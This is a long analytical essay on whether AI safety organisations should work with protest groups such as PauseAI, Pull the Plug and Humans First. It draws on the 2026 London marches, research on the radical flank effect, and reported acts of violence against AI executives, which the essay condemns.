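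Climate campaigners had an advantage because governments publish emissions every year. Leicht is right that nobody can measure the risk of extinction in the same way, but supporters can see whether a company keeps a promise. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published a letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given the AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody can show that the letter caused the change, but results like this could keep a movement's members motivated.

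Separate branding is another safeguard, and it takes little effort. PauseAI UK kept its own sign-up page and demands for the joint march in February 2026, so anyone who signed up with it knew what it wanted. This is a joint event with separate demands on the ladder of options, and it avoids the conflationary alliance because each partner says what it means. However, it can't stop the other partner's speakers from addressing the crowd.

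Leicht would prefer narrower groups, each with a clear constituency and one issue, and gives the example of Encode, which combined its image as a youth organisation with a campaign for laws against sexual images of children. A group like that has less to lose if its message drifts, because it never claimed to represent all of AI safety. A safety organisation could work with it on a single bill and part ways afterwards without either side feeling betrayed.

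### The London marches of 2026

The February march tested these safeguards. Nine months later its two main partners held separate marches, two weeks apart.

| | 28 February | 21 November | 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and smaller partners | PauseAI UK | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion |
| Route | AI companies' offices around King's Cross | BBC headquarters to Downing Street | BBC headquarters to Downing Street |
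| Crowd | About 300 at the peak | Between "hundreds" and about 1,000 | Hundreds |
| Main demands | A pause in frontier research; citizens' assemblies on AI | A treaty to pause training of the most advanced models | Regulation of AI and data centres; a public say in decisions |

The February figures differ partly because Pull the Plug's 500 covers the whole day, while the 300 covers only the busiest moment. Miller called even the 300 highly uncertain, since people came and went and nobody could see the whole crowd from one place. The volunteer who wrote of "thousands" for Extinction Rebellion UK was probably giving an impression from inside the march.

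If half of the marchers came with Pull the Plug, PauseAI brought about 150 people. Miller thought that estimate was a bit low, because many marchers supported both groups and more people had signed up through PauseAI than through its partner. If so many supported both, the groups' supporters were less distinct than their websites.

The speakers, like the marchers, had varied concerns. According to Transformer, Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI Global, told the marchers that they disagreed about much but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down." PauseAI's organising director, Irina Tavera, talked about autonomous weapons and compared AI with the early years of nuclear arms. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Many marchers brought up data centres and water. A children's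 illustrator had made a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A passer-by who didn't know who had organised the march might not have guessed that half of the organisers wanted to stop frontier training.

Even the word "pause" meant different things to the two groups. PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to frontier research until developers know how to build powerful AI safely. Extinction Rebellion's volunteer also wrote that the marchers "were asking for a pause", but meant time for the public to decide what AI is for and who should control it. That pause would end once the public had decided, perhaps in favour of carrying on, whether or not researchers had solved the technical problem. This is a small example of a conflationary alliance, although nobody seems to have intended one.

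PauseAI nonetheless controlled how outsiders remembered the day. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) wrote that more than 300 people had marched to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. This wording favoured PauseAI, since many of the marchers had come with a partner that was demanding citizens' assemblies. The release described the partners' separate aims further down, but foreign reporters looking back in November repeated the opening claim. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, gives the same number of marchers, the same route and the same demand, and doesn't mention Pull the Plug. A short press release may therefore protect an organisation's message better than long negotiations over who speaks.

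By the autumn, PauseAI UK needed partners less. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported in September that tens of thousands of people had signed up within days, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. The extinction message attracted more people than any march had, which is some evidence against Leicht's view that a movement would have to grow by other means. But signing up takes little effort, and even if all of November's marchers were new recruits, at most about one in twenty of those who joined went on to march.

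The November march kept to PauseAI's subject. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, describes placards warning of "the stupidest way to die" and speakers calling for stricter rules. One marcher told reporters that the world should ban superintelligence as it had banned CFCs. The agency reported "hundreds" of marchers, while CiudadCCS and Mills put the crowd at about 1,000. Either way, PauseAI UK probably drew more people alone than it had with Pull the Plug in February.

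Two weeks later, Pull the Plug's marchers followed giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg along the same route. Kumar reported that they complained of job losses, inequality, biased systems and data centres' use of water and electricity. Some carried placards that PauseAI's members could have carried too, reading "Stop AI before it stops us". PauseAI was free to come, since Pull the Plug had invited "any and all organisations" worried about AI, but none of the blocs on Pull the Plug's sign-up form was for AI safety.

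The reports of the two marches don't show whether PauseAI and Pull the Plug had stopped working together, and they give no reason for the separate marches. The groups may have quarrelled, or they may just have had different plans. Since the spring, Miller had wanted PauseAI to hold a bigger protest of its own, and Pull the Plug had found a larger partner in Extinction Rebellion. Both groups might also have thought that two marches would get more news coverage than one. A safety organisation considering either group as a partner should ask them why they marched separately.

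Whatever the reason, PauseAI UK kept its demand intact in the coalition. This is weak evidence against the strongest form of Leicht's prediction, because the partners shared only one march and Leicht was describing what happens over years, as supporters lose patience. PauseAI also already had a name, a website and its own members. A policy institute with no public following would have had fewer of these advantages.

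Pull the Plug's message has changed more. In September one of its protesters interrupted a technology event in London and told the audience that people were afraid of a 10% chance that AI would wipe everyone out within ten years. Anadolu Ajansı's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi* also quotes the protester calling for some AI activities to stop temporarily. So a group formed around present harms took up extinction while the subject was in the news, but by December had left it out of its invitation. A protest group's message can evidently drift towards a safety organisation's concerns as well as away from them.

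A group's name protects its message only if it states the group's demand accurately. PauseAI's name does this, but Pull the Plug's suggests switching AI off. The group describes itself on its website as "not against tech" and wants to end big companies' control of AI.

### What to leave unsaid and what to correct

The protester at the London event also claimed that 500 data centres were driving two thirds of the country into drought. Data centres can strain a local water supply, but a drought on that scale comes from a lack of rain. A safety organisation marching with Pull the Plug would have to decide how to respond to the claim. The organisation might be tempted to do nothing, since the claim makes people angry at companies it also wants to restrain.

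Masley thinks safety organisations should never use such claims, and knows of none that do. Many of the popular stories have a simple flaw. One widely read article was about a data centre whose neighbours' taps had run dry. Construction had caused the problem, but the headline led readers to blame the finished building's water use.

The first argument against borrowing these claims is that doing so would damage a safety organisation's credibility. Safety organisations ask the public to believe something extraordinary about the future. Listeners who catch them misleading people about something as easy to check as water use will reasonably suspect that the larger claim is also deceptive, or that people who fear extinction think the danger justifies dishonesty. Masley adds that false claims attract the wrong members. Someone who joined because of a bad statistic and won't let anyone question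 it is unlikely to judge uncertain arguments about advanced AI well.

Some of the claims also undermine the safety message. People who believe that each question to a chatbot wastes a bottle of water often conclude that AI is useless too. Some refuse to try it, so they never see how fast it is improving, and Masley considers that rapid improvement the easiest argument for taking the danger seriously. A safety organisation that encouraged this belief might lose support for rules on powerful models while gaining it for a data-centre ban.

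One reader of Masley's essay found it hard to show that honesty helps, because people still spread falsehoods about effective altruists who had tried to be accurate. Honesty can also put an organisation at a disadvantage, since opponents with large budgets feel free to exaggerate. Correcting an ally in public can embarrass them just before a vote, and residents who distrust a developer may take the corrector for the company's spokesperson. People who repeat wrong numbers about water may still have a fair complaint about secret contracts or rising bills.

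These are good reasons to be tactful and not to correct every placard, but they don't justify repeating a false claim. The same reader admitted that a record of being right and honest had made effective altruism more attractive to them, and officials who rely on a policy institute's figures have even more reason to care about the institute's record. Masley doesn't want to shun people who believe the statistics, and suggests talking to them as one would to an intelligent friend who is wrong about one question.

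An organisation can leave a good deal unsaid without deceiving anyone. A speaker at a rally about jobs doesn't have to estimate the chance of extinction, but should do so if asked, and shouldn't invent a different motive for being there. In February, a passer-by asked an Extinction Rebellion volunteer about her biggest fears. She thought first of warfare and surveillance but began with data centres, which were easier to explain. Her answer was honest because she did worry about their effect on nature. The same answer would have been misleading from a researcher who cared only about losing control of AI.

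An organisation has the strongest duty to correct false claims in anything that carries its name. It should ask its partner to remove a false claim from a joint leaflet, and refuse to sign if the partner keeps it. It should also speak up when a demand it supports depends on a false claim, because legislators may later discover that the reason they gave for a law was false. When the claim is in a partner's own speech, a private message with the correct figures is usually enough. If a reporter asks about the claim, the organisation should say that it disagrees.

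Safety groups also have claims of their own to check. PauseAI's February press release quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that "most experts" put the chance of extinction between 10% and 50% if companies build superintelligence. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for a paper published in 2024, 38% to 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The survey questions didn't exactly match Russell's claim, and the results are alarming, but they don't clearly amount to "most". An organisation that asks Pull the Plug to drop its claim about drought should be ready to correct this claim too.

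## Does association with protesters damage a safety organisation's credibility?

People who favour abstention fear that officials, AI companies and the public will judge every safety organisation by the worst conduct of any protester. An organisation that shares a stage with a protester can't control what that protester does a month later.

Leicht gives two reasons to expect such damage. Only a small expert audience knows the arguments for AI safety in any detail, so most people will learn about the subject from the news, and protests get into the news more easily than research does. AI safety also has political opponents, who will blame the whole field for any protester's mistake. Leicht points to the damage the field suffered after the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and AI safety donor who was later convicted of fraud. But avoiding protests does not protect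 an organisation from scandals involving its donors.

A LessWrong writer argued in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* that persuasion works best on people who are new to a subject, and that early protests would introduce many people to AI risk through "those crazy fringe protestors". One reader called this a strong conclusion with no evidence, and the writer asked in return for evidence that small protests help. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about such risks, agreed that activism wouldn't work until people knew more, but thought groups like PauseAI were helping to inform them.

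Researchers have run many experiments on how the public reacts to disruptive protests, mostly climate protests. The evidence on how officials react is limited to a few people's accounts, and there is hardly any on the staff of AI companies.

### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat by Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI. Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed* reported that Kirchner, 27, had allegedly threatened to shoot OpenAI employees. He had helped start the group the year before with a commitment to non-violence, but had grown angry that peaceful protest was achieving so little. Stop AI denounced him for allegedly assaulting a colleague. PauseAI also condemned violence, although Kirchner belonged to a different group.

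Stop AI suffered most from the affair. Fortune (2026) reported that the group lost its momentum after Kirchner disappeared, and that he was still missing in mid-April 2026. The day before the report, the group wrote on X that it had removed both Kirchner and its other co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, in 2025.

Fortune covered the group because of a second incident. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, setting an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt. Prosecutors say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) cites a federal complaint that quotes his writing about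 "our impending extinction".

Moreno-Gama had also posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server, according to Transformer. That is about one every three weeks over two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", but the messages still led reporters to ask about the group.

The case against him is unresolved. In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, the Associated Press (2026) reported. He also faces federal charges. The FBI called the attack planned and targeted. His public defender, Diamond Ward, accused prosecutors of turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. After a hearing on 8 July, Ward said the defendant had been in acute psychosis at the time of the incident, according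 to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but his lawyers weren't asking for it. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

Nobody seems to have measured opinion of safety organisations before and after the attack. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters taken two months afterwards. A majority preferred measures for the safe deployment of AI to a ban or to no rules. Support for safety measures had not collapsed, but without an earlier survey for comparison, it is unclear whether the attack reduced it. Illinois also passed its audit law three months after the attack.

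People who worked on AI condemned the attack on the AI executive, but Transformer found commenters on Reddit and Instagram joking about it approvingly and asking how to pay the attacker's bail. An official who reads such comments may conclude that the movement has a violent following, which could damage the credibility of a safety organisation associated with it.

The Center for AI Safety had a much closer association with John Sherman, whom it employed for a little over two weeks. It parted ways with him when podcast clips surfaced of his remark about burning down AI labs. The centre said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the wording, and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down once they learned that companies were risking their lives.

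The centre acted fast and has suffered no lasting harm that outsiders can see. Sherman has stayed in the field and now runs two organisations of his own. The remark had nothing to do with a protest, so an organisation that avoids marches but hires outspoken communicators takes much the same risk.

### How the public judges a movement's moderates

A movement's radical groups can affect support for its moderate ones, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. The effect can be positive, if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable by contrast, or negative, if people dislike the radicals and assume the moderates are similar.

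Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in a study of donations to seven large American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). He found that white donors gave more to moderate organisations as others became more radical. However, the donation data can't establish which change caused the other. Radicals may have turned to harsher tactics because moderates were already winning most of the support, in which case the moderates' income would have risen anyway.

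*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 Americans in total. Participants read about one invented group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description never changed. The researchers varied whether the first group wanted moderate or radical changes, and whether it used moderate or radical tactics. In the climate experiment, the radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

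People who had read about radical tactics liked the moderate group slightly better. Support for the moderate group was 5.25 rather than 5.01 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and 73.2 rather than 69.3 out of 100 in the climate experiment. Both differences are about a seventh of a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen reader from the radical-tactics condition would be more supportive than one from the other condition about 54% of the time. Republicans and Democrats reacted alike.

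In the first experiment, support for the radical group was almost a point lower when it used radical tactics, a drop about four times the size of the moderate group's gain. Two of the same researchers had found a similar loss of support in earlier work. *The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, describes six experiments on movements from animal rights to opposition to abortion, with 3,399 participants according to the psychology site Psyciencia. People supported a movement less when it blocked highways or vandalised property, mainly because they identified with it less.

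Radical demands had hardly any effect on the moderate group in the 2022 experiments. If this holds for AI, a lawful march for a permanent ban should neither help nor harm a policy institute that wants audits, even if the public finds the ban extreme. Reporters and voters would judge the institute by how its associates behave, which is easier to check in advance than how people will react to their demands.

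Real protests give weaker results. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* surveyed the same 1,415 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, blocked London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to warm more to Friends of the Earth. The Lab's director, writing in the British magazine Big Issue, cites the version published in 2024 as an example of the radical flank effect.

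The survey had no comparison group that missed the protests, and a United Nations climate summit took place at the same time. Based on the Lab's figures, the protests seem to explain only part of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on average, and each one-point increase was associated with a rise of 0.09 in support. Even if that link is entirely causal, it accounts for about 0.02 (0.21 × 0.09) of the 0.06 rise in support, or about a third.

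The largest experiment found that reading about extreme tactics did not make people like a more moderate group any better. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports on 8,001 French adults, some of whom read about a peaceful march, an occupied office, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the less people supported the group responsible, the movement and climate policies such as a carbon tax. Simpson and colleagues had warned that their own design favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. This may partly explain why the results differed, but the French experiment was also run in a different country and described different protests.

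It is less clear whether disruption harms the cause itself. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which blockades and spray paint turned people against the activists but not against the wider movement or climate action. A survey experiment by Joly, of the Free University of Berlin, also found that obstructive protests were unpopular but did not significantly change people's views of the protesters' goals.

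*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from the most realistic test, a British trial by Vandeweerdt and a collaborator that used 100 real newspaper and web articles about disruptive protests. Compared with 649 people who read nothing, the 2,573 who read one article were more likely to name the environment as a leading national problem. Support for environmental policies was 3% higher, against a baseline of 47%, but 5% fewer called themselves environmentalists, against a baseline of 54%. A safety organisation that wants a law passed might accept this trade-off more readily than one that wants to recruit members.

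The studies all found that disruptive groups lose support. Their findings differ on whether a separate moderate group gains support, but none found that it loses any. The public therefore seems unlikely to punish a safety organisation for protests by a group it has no ties to. If the organisation joins that group's campaign, the findings on disruptive groups may be a better guide to how the public will respond.

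All of this evidence concerns climate, animals and older causes. No published experiment seems to have tested how protests about AI affect opinion of safety organisations. The nearest is *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and concluded that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. That suggests caution about partisan campaigns, but it doesn't show how people would react to a blockade of an AI company.

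### Can people tell the groups apart?

Leicht accepts that radical groups can benefit moderate ones, but only if the public sees the two as clearly distinct. He considers that separation "very unlikely" for a movement that safety funders have deliberately built. The same donors would be paying for both the protesters and the policy institutes, and an opponent could show this with a list of grants.

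Simpson and colleagues offer some support for the condition. They predicted that the benefit would shrink, and possibly turn into harm, if opponents convinced people that the two groups were really one or closely allied, and that it would grow if the moderates openly disowned the radicals. They left these predictions for future research. Their moderate groups neither disowned the radicals nor worked with them, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a safety organisation does either.

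The ties that Leicht describes are real. Speakers at the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026 included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch. Michaël Trazzi, who organised the protest, had been a fellow at The Frame, which trains video-makers. A hostile reporter could easily link all of these people and organisations.

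Protest groups have weaker financial ties to safety organisations than Leicht's argument might suggest. In an appeal to effective altruists, PauseAI put its total resources since 2023 at $600,000, which is little for an international organisation, so any secret backing from large safety funders must have been small. A small grant can still look bad, because opponents care more about the donor's name than about the sum.

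The general public may be unable to confuse AI safety organisations with protest groups because few voters could name a single safety organisation. Akshyae Singh, of The Frame, told Transformer that most people's response to the field is "Who are you guys?" By comparison, 92% of the British adults surveyed said they had heard of Just Stop Oil by the end of the motorway protests, and Friends of the Earth had been well known for decades. Protesters can't make a safety organisation look more reasonable or less credible to people who have never heard of it. Its reputation may still suffer later if voters first hear its name in a story about a firebomb.

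How distinct an organisation appears also depends on which protesters it approaches. Nobody is likely to mistake a policy institute for a group of Arkansas residents worried about their water supply, and Leicht expects much less guilt by association from movements that the public doesn't identify with AI safety. PauseAI and Stop AI are easier to confuse with the institutes because they use the same arguments about extinction. A safety organisation therefore risks its reputation most by working with the groups whose aims are closest to its own, but the groups that pose the least risk are the most likely to pull its message towards other causes.

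Any benefit from a radical flank goes to organisations that stay visibly separate from it. A safety organisation could therefore gain a little from a disruptive protest by doing nothing, and lose that gain by joining. Contact with protesters wouldn't reduce this visible separation as long as it stayed private. Supplying facts to both protesters and legislators would probably reduce it less than signing a joint demand with protesters.

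Moreno-Gama's case shows that keeping away from protest groups gives safety organisations only limited protection. Prosecutors quote his fear of extinction, an idea that safety researchers had developed and published for years before PauseAI existed. An opponent who wants to blame AI safety for the attack can cite those publications, whether or not those researchers have ever attended a march.

### Officials and AI companies

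Officials pay closer attention than voters do, and those who check grants will find ties that the public never notices. Leicht reported in September 2025 that senior members of the Trump administration were watching who funded AI safety work and readily dismissed advice they could trace to the field's major donors. But the suspicion Leicht describes was directed at think tanks and their funders, and protesters did not cause it.

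Democrats could be suspicious too. Transformer cites a former Biden official who told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs [effective altruists] are the devil". A safety organisation that expects a protest to damage its reputation in Washington should first find out whether that reputation is good.

In 2025, PauseAI and safety lobbyists both opposed a ban on state AI laws, and the campaign against it succeeded. Leicht thinks PauseAI's presence did no harm only because its contribution was tiny beside that of Steve Bannon and other conservatives, so nobody could present the opposition as the work of activists. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the one clear case of a protest group and safety lobbyists being on the same side can't show whether protest groups discredit their allies.

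Other politicians have dealt openly with protest groups. PauseAI has held a conference at the European Parliament, where one member said that she agreed with the group but could not act without public support. British politicians signed PauseAI UK's letter about Google DeepMind, although the group was known for organising protests. These politicians chose to take part, so we can't infer much from them about the undecided or hostile ones a policy institute most needs to persuade. Their involvement does show that a record of lawful protest doesn't disqualify a group everywhere, but not how officials would treat an institute whose partner had broken the law.

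How much a link to protesters harms an institute therefore depends on who is in office. If the committee chair already dislikes AI companies, the link may do no harm and may even suggest that the institute has voters behind it. But if the chair is looking for a reason to ignore the institute, a photograph from a controversial rally would provide one. An institute that expects to lobby for decades should consider the less friendly chair, because old photographs will still be available when power changes hands.

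For technical researchers who need access to unreleased models, the most important audience is AI company staff. Companies can ignore protesters with few consequences. In 2025 Reichstadter went on hunger strike for 30 days outside Anthropic to demand that it pause its work, and Pi and colleagues found no report of any dialogue with the company. Polite pressure may work better, if the politicians' letter contributed to Google DeepMind's later cooperation.

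After the threats and the firebomb, company staff also have reason to be cautious for their own safety. The judge in Moreno-Gama's case ordered him to stay away from Altman and other AI executives if he is ever released. An employee who has sat through a lockdown may not care whether a researcher's friends belong to PauseAI, which forbids illegal acts, or Stop AI, whose members have blocked doors. But many people on the companies' safety teams know the protesters' arguments well, and some know the protesters, so they are better placed than a stranger to see that a researcher who gave a talk at a march is no threat.

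There seems to be no public case of a company cutting off a research group because of its links to protesters. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company can stop answering emails without explaining why, and a group that has lost access may keep quiet in the hope of getting it back.

### Does organising prevent violence or feed it?

A reputation for non-violence is worth little if the movement causes attacks, but Celia Ford argued in Transformer that a movement can help prevent them. Safety researchers had told the public that AI might kill everyone before they had built a movement through which frightened people could act, and Ford thought the attack on Altman's house may have been a foreseeable consequence. Ford also drew a comparison with climate change, where decades of activism and dire warnings have not led to the violence against oil executives that one would expect if such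 warnings reliably radicalised people.

The comparison with the climate movement is some evidence that a large movement can frighten people without turning them into killers. It can't show that organising kept them peaceful, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the movement. The two fears also have different timescales. Most climate activists expect damage to build up over decades, which leaves time for elections and lawsuits. Someone who expects AI to kill them within two years may see much less point in waiting for the next election.

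The opposing argument is that a movement attracts angry people, brings them together, and can't control what the impatient ones do in its name, especially as it grows. Stop AI is the obvious example. Kirchner helped to run the group, which marched, blocked doors and was regularly in the news, so he had as much of a lawful outlet as anyone could. By most accounts, he lost faith in non-violence because he had tried it and thought it too slow, which Ford's theory doesn't explain well.

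But Kirchner's colleagues noticed the change and acted on it. According to the group, he assaulted a member who had refused him access to its funds and feared he might get a weapon. Members then told the police they were worried about what he might do. When he missed a court hearing, they went to his flat, found it unlocked and empty, and raised the alarm. OpenAI could lock its doors because other activists had warned it. If a man with the same beliefs had belonged to no group, there might have been no warning.

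Moreno-Gama's case is closer to Ford's account. He worked at a pizzeria in Texas and went to community college, far from the marches in San Francisco, and his known connection with PauseAI consisted of messages on a chat server. One could equally argue that nobody had given him anything useful to do or that the chat kept him thinking about extinction. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, neither explanation may matter much, because he could have fixated on some other fear.

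Two cases are far too few to settle the question, and more cases might not help. The people most frightened of AI are more likely than others to join a protest group and probably also more likely to consider violence, so we would expect to find some attackers among the members even if the groups had calmed most people down. Researchers would have to compare equally frightened people who had and had not joined a group, and nobody seems to have done this for AI.

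The cases do suggest a difference between kinds of group. Stop AI's members met every week and knew one another, so they could see that Kirchner was changing. PauseAI's Discord was open to anyone, and Moreno-Gama posted there as "Butlerian Jihadist", after the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. People who knew him might have asked what he meant by the name, but on a public server it passed as another science fiction joke.

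## What happens when a safety organisation sets up or funds a protest group?

A safety organisation that distrusts the existing protest groups can start its own, choose the first leaders and write the rules. The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit that had briefly employed John Sherman, did this in January 2026 with Humans First, which coordinated protests in 42 American states six months later. But by August the group had changed its politics and main subject and lost two of its three best-known leaders, and several of Trump's allies were calling it a fake.

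The fullest account is Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also given the centre more than $10 million, a connection Transformer disclosed in the article. The account should therefore be read with care, but it is still usable because it relies mostly on named participants and includes details that embarrass the centre.

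### From a cross-party movement to a conservative one

Joe Allen was an editor at *War Room*, Steve Bannon's talk show, when AI became his main subject. He objected to transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from human limits, and thought it should trouble Christians in particular. Allen never accepted that AI would probably destroy humanity, but he thought the people who feared this had a message that could start a movement. In 2025 he met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, two of the centre's directors. By his account, they began discussing Humans First that summer.

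Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California in January. The centre lent the group money, which it was to repay from donations. The centre's staff had been asking others in AI safety who could lead conservatives. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended Amy Kremer, whom he knew from the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. Kremer had organised some of the movement's earliest rallies and chaired the organisation that ran its national bus tours. She had also helped get the permit for the rally that came before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Steinhauser valued her ability to bring out crowds and handle the press.

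Humans First launched publicly in March, with Kremer leading its right wing and Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, leading its left. Its first big campaign asked politicians to refuse money from the large AI companies and their investors. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a meeting of nearly 75 people at a Manhattan church that month. Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, shared an essay on X that accused effective altruists of inventing the group. His post got more than 21 million views.

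A month after the meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer as chair. In Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer explained the change by saying that left and right use different words and work in different ways. Transformer thought the critics had also played a significant part. The two explanations fit together, since a leader whose followers distrust the left has most to lose from being accused of working with it. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside the parties, quit. McCoy helped split the left wing into its own group and then quit too. By August nobody had announced a director for that group.

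The new Humans First began with a demand that many safety organisations share. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), more than 60 Trump allies signed a letter in May urging the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Kremer, Bannon, Steinhauser and a representative of the Future of Life Institute among the signatories.

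The group then turned to data centres. In June, Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported plans for rallies in at least 13 places. Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) reported 142 on 18 July. Lexington Institute's *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers* counted 12 to 15 people at one in West Virginia, while Transformer reported more than 30 in Kenilworth, New Jersey, despite a flood and wildfire smoke. If most sites drew between 15 and 30 people, the day's total was roughly 2,000 to 4,300. Two sites are a poor sample, but even the lower figure is well above the turnout at any march on an AI company.

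In August, *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'* (Parks, 2026) reported that Kremer would lead a bus tour against data centres. *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* (Talcott, 2026) noted that the route crossed key midterm states and would create problems for Republican candidates there, although Kremer sits on the Republican National Committee. The tour had reached Lincoln, Illinois, by late September (Raju, 2026, *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln*).

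The centre founded a cross-party group concerned with who controls AI, but within six months the group was conservative and mainly protesting against buildings. The message drift was only partial, since Kremer was still lobbying Congress on AI safety in late July. One of the first leaders of Humans First took over about three months after it was incorporated, which is faster than founders might expect if they assume they would lose control gradually as members join and vote.

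### Why a sponsor can weaken a protest

Astroturfing means presenting a campaign as a spontaneous movement of citizens when an interested party organised or paid for it. Leicht warned safety funders about it in September 2025, when the centre was already talking to Allen.

The warning depends on how officials interpret a protest. A senator who gets 5,000 angry calls cares about them mainly as a sign that many other people feel the same way, and much less for the callers' own votes. If the senator assumes that each unprompted caller stands for 100 silent voters, the calls represent 500,000 people. If a newspaper then reveals that a campaign group recruited half the callers, and the senator can't tell which half, the estimate drops to about 250,000. Even the callers nobody recruited now count for half as much.

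Leicht feared this second effect most. Polls already showed wide support for regulating AI, and that support had helped to defeat the ban on state AI laws in the Senate in July 2025. Leicht thought the ban failed because senators believed the public anger was genuine and the ban's supporters had no good answer to it. If safety organisations had been building groups on the populist right beforehand, the ban's supporters could have pointed to the sponsors to dismiss the anger.

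Supporters of movement-building reply that votes count no matter who organised the voters. The Tea Party is good evidence for this view. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, dismissed it as astroturf in April 2009, and organisations with wealthy donors helped to run its rallies. Republicans gained 63 House seats the next year. Sapiens First, a new group that wants to organise voters on AI, cites *Do Political Protests Matter?*, which compared places where it rained on the day of the main 2009 rallies with places where it stayed dry. The dry places had larger rallies and later cast more Republican votes, so the rallies seem to have changed votes even though national organisations backed them.

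Leicht argues that legislators use protests to judge public opinion and will trust a protest less if somebody arranged for the crowd to be there. Pelosi's example shows that this distrust can be mistaken, but a safety organisation that wants a law passed this year gains little if an official discovers the mistake at the next election.

How much the sponsor matters also depends on what else officials know about public opinion. On data centres they have polls and dozens of local votes, so they hardly need a protest to learn what people think. *The GOP'S Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026) describes Republicans in Texas, Michigan and Florida changing sides by August as the polls moved, after five months of accusations against Humans First. No town has voted on whether the government should test powerful models before release. Officials would therefore learn more from a protest about testing than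 from one about data centres, and they would lose more if they discounted it because a safety organisation had arranged it.

### What the critics got right and wrong

The essay Sacks shared was *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, by Jordan Schachtel, publisher of The Dossier, where it appeared. Others repeated or extended the charge. In June The Daily Wire, a conservative site, described the group's populism as packaging, and the next month *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) made a similar claim. Several critics had interests of their own. Schachtel is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, an advocacy group. Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille, helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC network.

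| Charge | Who made it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| The Center for AI Safety created Humans First | The Dossier | True. Two of its staff incorporated the group, and the centre lent it money |
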